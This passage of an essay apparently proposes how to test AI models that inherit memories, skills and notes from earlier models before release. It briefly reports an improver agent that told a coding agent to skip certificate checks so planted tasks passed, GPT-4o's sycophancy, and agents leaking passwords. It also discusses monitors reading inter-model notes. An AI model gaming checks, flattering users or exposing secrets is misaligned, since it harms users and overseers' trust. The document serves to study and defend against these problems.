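The developers' own frameworks raise a similar question about what has to stay below a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High capability level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The Critical level requires safeguards even during development. If GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI placed below Critical for cybersecurity, performed far better with Astra's scripts, OpenAI would have to decide whether that classification applied to Sol alone or to Sol with the scripts. In August 2026,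 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU Code and California's SB 53. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, some that it uses internally. According to a summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. Connecting a new model to a large library of old scripts might count as such an integration.

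Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, relies on regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic explains that it usually takes some reassurance from the good record of earlier models, but gave that record less weight for this model because the jump in ability was unusually large. After a large jump, the old model's record with its own notes is probably also a poorer guide to the new model.

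The same report argues that a complicated harmful plan would have trouble spreading unnoticed among many copies of the model, because the copies communicate through text that automated monitors and staff can check. Inherited notes are another such text channel, from an old model to a new one. The argument applies to them only if a person or a monitor reads them. That may happen inside Anthropic, but many customers never look at their agent's notes.

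California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that both laws make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. How a model is tested therefore depends largely on what its developer's framework promises. Incident reports could reveal that an upgraded agent had misused its old notes, but only after the harm. A replacement model is easy to recognize as a new release, but it is harder to say when an unchanged model has become a different system because its memory has grown.

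### Testing what successors do with old changes

The most direct proposal for testing comes from a survey of self-improving systems, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The survey covers systems that save changes to their prompts, memories, tools or weights, and that can also revise how they make such changes. In the survey, a successor is a later version of the same system, often with the same underlying model. A product that gets a new model and keeps its old notes is similar, so the proposal should mostly apply to it too.

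They recommend testing whether a successor invokes a saved change, follows it and benefits from it. These are separate questions because an agent can write a useful instruction and then fail to open it, or open it and do something else. They also help to explain a low score:

| What the test shows | Example | What it means for an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model never opens the skill | Giampieri's agent ignored new skills in all 198 attempts that offered them | The test shows nothing about what the model could do with the skill |
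| The model opens the skill but doesn't follow it | The smallest Qwen went back to its usual way of reading long documents | A stronger model, or a user who insists, might get more from the skill |
| The model follows the skill without benefit | Gemini-3.5-Flash did worse when it followed the smallest Qwen's spreadsheet advice | This skill doesn't help, but a better one might |

Pu and colleagues suggest estimating how much the inherited material contributes by turning off access to it at a given point and comparing the results. They also argue that a property verified in one version needs checking again when later versions inherit, combine or transform its changes. By that standard, a safety test of the old model with its notes wouldn't count as a test of the new model with the same notes.

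A benefit to the user isn't enough to justify a release, since a skill can make an agent both faster and less safe. The survey therefore proposes checking performance and safety together across a series of versions. If an agent must never disclose private data, the whole series fails if any version discloses it, even if the first and last versions pass. This is stricter than testing once before release, and it would catch bad behavior that appears for a while and then disappears.

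These proposals come from a survey of other people's work, and few studies meet comparable standards. The survey cites an audit of 26 studies that claimed to improve how a system improves itself. Only four compared the earlier and later methods with the same starting material and equal budgets.

One experiment in the survey shows why inherited changes need their own test. Researchers planted benchmark tasks that used websites with self-signed security certificates, which a normal check rejects. In response, an agent assigned to improve a coding agent gave it a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions of the coding agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

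## What would a pre-release test with inherited state need?

The test would need realistic samples of state from earlier models, tasks whose answers aren't in those samples, and enough comparison runs to explain the scores. The procedure proposed below combines methods from the studies so far, none of which tried all of them together.

1. List everything the product will carry over to the new model.
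2. Collect real state, or grow some by running the old model through a series of tasks.
3. Choose about ten states that differ in age, size, field and usefulness, and freeze them.
4. Check that no state contains answers to the test tasks.
5. Fix the decision rule.
6. Run the new model under five conditions, on tasks that cover dangerous capability, safe conduct and ordinary work.
7. Publish the results for each state.
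8. Release the model in stages, with a tested way back.

### What will carry over?

Besides the obvious items (memories, instruction files and skills), the list of inherited state should include the search index, old transcripts, saved permissions and any scheduled helpers that the old model set up. For each item, the developer notes whether the harness loads it automatically and whether the new model can change it.

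The list can get long. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the memory stores in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies. One session can use up to eight stores, each with up to 2,000 memories of up to 100 kilobytes. Agents can share a store, so a team that upgrades its agent may change the notes that another team's agent reads.

### Where to get the state

| Source | Realism | Privacy risk | Cost |
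|---|---|---|---|
| Users who consent | Highest, though volunteers may be unusual | High | Cheap to collect, expensive to protect |
| De-identified user state | High, but some personal detail is missing | Lower, though the remaining details may identify someone | Moderate |
| Staff members' own agents | High for programming, low for most other uses | Moderate, mainly company secrets | Low |
| Old model run through prepared tasks | As good as the tasks | Low if the people are invented | High in computing time |

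Williams and colleagues explain that WildChat offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. A developer could make users a similar offer for their memory stores and skill libraries. But a memory store also describes the user's family and coworkers, who haven't agreed to its release.

When de-identifying inherited state, it helps to replace names with plausible alternatives, as *MobileMem* (2026) does with data from real users. If one note in a memory store says Dana is allergic to nuts and another says Dana is coming on Friday, changing "Dana" to "Maria" in both keeps the connection between them, while deleting the name loses it. The developer has to make the same replacements in the transcripts and skills, then rebuild the search index from the edited text.

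Invented users avoid most of these problems. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) provides profiles of 100,000 synthetic people, including their households, their histories and a record of where each piece of data came from, though it doesn't claim to be a formal privacy mechanism or a perfect model of a population. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) builds its memory test entirely from synthetic personas and conversations. These histories become inherited state only after the old model has worked through them and written its own notes, with whatever omissions and bad habits it would have in real use.

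Invented users can be too alike. *MobileMem* warns that relying directly on language models to invent them often limits their variety, so it starts from real records that show which apps people use but not the content in them. A developer could count how often people correct their agent or save a skill, and use those counts to design the task series.

A developer can get states of different ages by taking regular snapshots as a history unfolds, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. Their invented medical practice had 13 patients with overlapping stories, which gave the assistant realistic opportunities to confuse one patient with another. Ten snapshots of one history still count as one history when the developer calculates the uncertainty.

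To grow state for the test, a company also needs access to the old model. If it buys its models from Anthropic or OpenAI, it should grow that state before the old model's retirement date. After that, it will have only what its agents happened to save.

I expect a mix of mostly grown states and a few real ones to work best. The developer knows the full history of the grown states and can publish it. If the real states give very different results, the grown ones probably aren't realistic enough.

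Real states must also be deletable, since people may withdraw their consent. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in 50 chat histories, then deleted them from the original records only. In about 20% of cases, questioning the agent could still recover a code from the summaries, the same rate as before the deletion. Cleaning the summaries too reduced this to zero. An inherited-state test makes even more copies, because the new model revises some states and writes new ones from the same history. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, found that many privacy policies don't make clear how long the product keeps memories. A test plan should set a deletion date that covers every copy.

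### Choosing and freezing the states

To test ordinary work and safe conduct, the developer can divide users' states into groups by age, size and field, then pick some at random from each group. This ensures that the sample includes large old libraries, which may be rare. The developer then weights the results by how common each group is.

When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators can look for the states most likely to help by checking which ones help the old model on practice tasks. They should also include a few states with promising procedures that the old model couldn't carry out, like the smallest Qwen's office-document skills.

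The sample should also include neglected skill libraries. *SkillOps* (2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for the defects that build up as people add and patch skills. Its automatic cleanup beat the strongest alternative by 8.8 points, so a test on cleaned libraries could give quite different results from one on the libraries people have. The developer should clean the libraries before testing only if the product will clean every user's library too.

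Each frozen state needs a record of how it came about. Goyal and Ray recommend recording the writer, its prompt, the embedding model and the settings of the search index. They also saved each store's checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the store changes. Several models may have written to one memory store, so the record should identify the writer of each entry where possible. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026), a study of an image-generating agent, counts every change to the skill library as a new version of the harness and labels each output with the harness and model versions.

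Every run then starts from the same snapshot. Managed Agents can attach a store as read-only, so the file system rejects any changes. If a task requires the agent to take notes, each run can have its own disposable copy. The harness should also start each run in a fresh session, since Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that context can carry over between test runs.

A pilot is worth running. In theirs, Goyal and Ray confirmed that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and fell further as they corrupted more of the memory. These checks exposed four bugs, one of which reused saved answers for supposedly independent repeats. Goyal and Ray also used 12 separate histories to estimate how many the main experiment needed. The first estimate was 248, because the notes kept only 46% of the necessary evidence and the scores were unstable.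 After they fixed the note-writing, 48 were enough.

### Do the states contain the answers?

The easiest protection is to set the test tasks aside before anyone builds the inherited state. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) reserved six tasks in each scenario for the test when it generated 21,000 conversations for building memories.

A developer that uses real state needs to search it for benchmark answers, because a user may already have worked on a public benchmark. The developer can check both the transcripts and the notes for exact answers, distinctive file names and long stretches of matching code. To catch reworded answers, it can give a model the state and the question but none of the tools the task normally requires. If the model still answers correctly, the developer should find out why.

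Inherited knowledge can be useful without being a leak. The test should measure how much a model benefits from a note explaining how a records system works, but a finished solution to one of the test tasks is a leak. A saved password for the target machine in a hacking test is harder to classify. It would be a leak if the test represents an attack on a new target, but a fair advantage if it represents an attacker returning to an old one. The developer has to decide which situation the test represents before looking at the scores.

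### The five conditions

| Condition | What the new model starts with | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No saved state | The starting point for the others |
| Inherited | The old model's state, unchanged | Compared with empty: how much the state helps or harms |
| Revised | The old state after the new model has edited it | Compared with inherited: whether the new model's edits improve it |
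| Own | State the new model built from the same experience | Compared with inherited: what it loses or gains by using the old model's state |
| Irrelevant text | Unrelated text of equal length | Compared with inherited: how much of the effect comes from the content |

Running the old model as well, with empty and inherited state, provides the other two scores for the upgrade interaction.

In the revised condition, the new model gets a fixed amount of time to edit each state. It can see the same transcripts it would have in the product, but not the test tasks. The developer then freezes the edited state. This condition matters most for safe conduct, because an edit that removes a rule about asking before acting could make the agent faster but less safe. Tools such as *SkillLens* (2026), which helps developers inspect how changing a skill affects behavior across cases and runs, could help find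 the edit responsible.

The developer should test the revised library as a whole, even if every skill works alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied pairs of small learned prompts that make a model transform a string of digits in two steps. When the prompts in each pair had been trained together, typical accuracy was 98.0% and 95.3% on two Qwen models. Replacing one prompt in each pair with another version of the same operation cut accuracy to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone. Written skills are very different and may tolerate replacement better, but a new model that rewrites five of thirty skills also creates untested combinations.

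The own-state condition works best with grown states, because a new model can repeat an invented year of work but not a real user's year. For a real user, it can only write notes from transcripts of what the old model did, and those transcripts omit anything the new model would have tried differently.

The irrelevant text should have the same format as the real state and load in the same way, so inherited skills should be compared with irrelevant skills, and inherited memories with irrelevant memories. This text controls only for length and may itself cause harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' developer agents exposed more passwords as unrelated conversations filled their memory. If the new model behaves equally badly with inherited notes and with irrelevant ones, the content of the inherited notes may not be the cause, but the product still has a problem.

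### Three sets of tasks

The dangerous-capability tasks are meant to measure the best performance anyone could plausibly get. Testers should therefore be free to improve the prompt, fix an obviously bad rule or allow more time, and they should report those scores separately.

The safe-conduct tasks should leave the inherited state as users have it. Some can use a fixed set of requests that gives the agent a chance to leak information, rely on an old approval or act without permission. Al-Tawaha and colleagues put unique strings in the password files of their developer agents and searched for them in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. This check doesn't require an AI judge, and it catches an agent that leaves a password out of its reply but copies it into a file. Testers should count the unsafe actions that the state prevents as well as those it causes.

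For ordinary work, the tasks should resemble what the product's users do. The results should include time and cost as well as success, because old instructions often waste effort without causing failures, as the outdated test command did for Sonnet 5.5.

### What would it cost?

Suppose one task set has 50 tasks, and the new model tries each three times. The empty condition takes 50 × 3 = 150 runs. With ten states, each of the other four conditions takes 50 × 3 × 10 = 1,500 runs. The total is 150 + 4 × 1,500 = 6,150 runs.

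Three task sets of this size would take 18,450 runs. Testing the old model in its two conditions would add 1,650 runs per set. If each state comes from 200 earlier tasks, building ten states would take 2,000 runs with the old model, and the new model would need another 2,000 to build its own. At an assumed $5 per run, the three sets and the state building would cost about $112,000, excluding the old model's test runs. A large developer could easily afford that for a major release, but most customers couldn't.

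A first screen could be far smaller. It could run each of 20 tasks once with an empty state and once with each of three inherited states, for 20 + 60 = 80 runs. That should be enough to detect a gain as large as the 50 points in the hospital-records experiment. It can't show whether a smaller gain comes from the inherited state's content or its length, whether the new model would do better with state it built itself, or what happens once the model starts editing the state it inherited.

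Three states is also a small sample. If one state in ten causes a problem, a test of three randomly chosen states will miss it 73% of the time, and a test of ten will miss it 35% of the time. Even finding no problems in ten states is compatible with as many as 26% of all states having one. Goyal and Ray recommend running the full test before approving any upgrade, whatever their 20-question check predicts. Likewise, a bad result on the screen can delay a release, but a good result shouldn't be enough to approve it.

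If the full test is too expensive, I would drop the irrelevant-text condition first. That saves 1,500 runs. The developer loses part of the explanation but still learns how the model performs with the state users have. If the developer wants to argue that the model is unable to do something, I would be more reluctant to drop the own-state condition, because the new model may do better with its own skills than with any it inherits.

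### Fixing the decision rule

The developer should write the rule down before seeing any results, and the rule should cover what the developer will do if the results are unclear. Goyal and Ray's signed plan set out their hypotheses, their threshold, the correction for running four tests, and the reasons for excluding data.

With the invented hacking threshold of 40%, the rule could be that the inability argument fails if the model scores 40% or more with any state. It passes this part of the test if the whole 95% interval is below 40% for every state. If every score is below 40% but at least one interval reaches 40%, evaluators would either run more tasks or treat the argument as having failed.

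This rule is demanding. With 50 tasks and three attempts at each, the model would have to score below about 27% to 32% with every state, depending on how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. If a model scores 35%, the test would need about 350 tasks to reduce the margin of error to five points. A developer with a model that close to the threshold may find it cheaper to add the safeguards than to run that many tasks.

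The developer could block the release if the new model does anything severely harmful, or if its rate of unsafe actions exceeds the old model's by more than a set margin when both are given the same inherited states. If the new model does moderately worse on ordinary work, the developer might only need to advise customers on which old instructions to delete.

The rule also has to cover runs that end early. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as failed if the model reached its output limit, which made sense for measuring whether repairs worked. In a hacking test, counting those runs as failures would favor the developer, because the model might have succeeded with more output. Testers should repeat those runs with a higher limit, and report refusals and answers from a fallback model separately.

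Finally, the rule should specify what happens if the scores are good but the testers are worried. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. The offline tests and a small trial with users looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. It also found that user memory worsened the problem in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

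### What to publish

A useful report would give the score for each state and condition, because an average can hide one state that takes a model past the threshold. It would also include:

- how the developer obtained and chose the states, with their ages, sizes and fields
- which models wrote them, and the versions of the harness and search index
- the number of tasks and repeats, and the uncertainty between states
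- what the search for leaked answers found
- the decision rule and every later change to it
- which kinds of inherited state the test left out

Such a test wouldn't require publishing anyone's memories. The developer could release the inherited states built for ordinary work so that others can repeat the test, and let an outside evaluator inspect the rest under supervision. The developer shouldn't publish a skill library that makes a model better at hacking. Checksums would let the evaluator confirm that the developer used the same files throughout.

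Customers can run a smaller version of this test on their own skills. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* tells companies to require an evaluation before using any skill in production. Anthropic's automatic scanning doesn't cover skills added before someone turned it on, so those may need a manual review. *Improving skill-creator* describes a benchmark that customers can rerun after a model update. If the new model passes without the skill, the skill may no longer be necessary.

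### Releasing the model in stages

The GPT-4o update reached all users in two days. OpenAI then monitored it for two days, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. OpenAI responded quickly, but problems with saved state can take longer to appear, as the refund habit of Shao and colleagues' customer service agent did. A developer should base the length of each release stage on the number of sessions the new model has had with the same state, as well as the number of days. The early stages should include some users with a lot of old saved state.

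A cautious developer could let the new model read the old store but write only to a new one. Anthropic suggests this for stores that have grown too large, and it would also suit an upgrade. The old notes stay intact, and the developer can easily see what the new model has added. But the new model can't correct outdated notes, so the two stores may contradict each other. The developer can merge them once the release looks safe. In Managed Agents, the dreaming process writes its condensed version to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged.

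If the upgrade includes a new embedding model and a rebuilt search index, the developer should also keep the old index. New memories then have to go into both indexes, or the old one will lack everything from the trial period. The developer may also want to confirm that the embedding model has really changed. Goyal and Ray's software compared the outputs of the two versions before each run, to avoid testing one model under two names.

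Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks each request and the memories retrieved for it before the agent replies. It caught 97% and 98% of the violations caused by memory in their two invented offices, though roughly half of its alarms were false. During a trial period, the harness could answer flagged requests without memory or send them to a person.

### Going back to the old model

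Switching back to the old model doesn't undo what the new one has written. The old model would have to work with its successor's condensed notes and rewritten skills, even if the new model had dropped an important rule from them. Any permissions the new model obtained and any helpers it scheduled could still be active.

OpenAI took about 24 hours to return all GPT-4o traffic to the previous version. Its account of the rollback covers the model and the system prompt but doesn't mention checking what the withdrawn version had saved to users' memories.

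Keeping old versions of the state is necessary, but it may not be enough. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), every old version of a skill stays on disk, but the agent loads only the newest. If a company using such a system switched back to the old model and did nothing else, that model would still load its successor's skills. Anthropic lets developers pin a particular version of a skill, which avoids the problem if someone recorded the right version before the upgrade.

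Managed Agents also saves a version of each memory whenever it changes. But the service may delete older versions after 30 days, so a company that discovers a problem on day 40 needs its own exported copy. No single command restores a whole store, so the developer has to retrieve the old version of each memory and write it back.

Restoring everything would also delete what users told the new model during the trial, such as a change of address. The audit log described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* shows which agent and session each memory came from, so a developer could review the new model's entries and keep the good ones. That becomes harder once the old model has summarized those entries in its own notes. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) explains that rollback requires an explicit record of which skill version replaced which. Memories need a similar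 record of which entries contributed to each summary.

The developer can test all this before the release, because the revised condition already produces ten states that the new model has edited. Testing the old model with these states would take another 1,500 runs per task set and show whether it can still work safely after the new model's edits.
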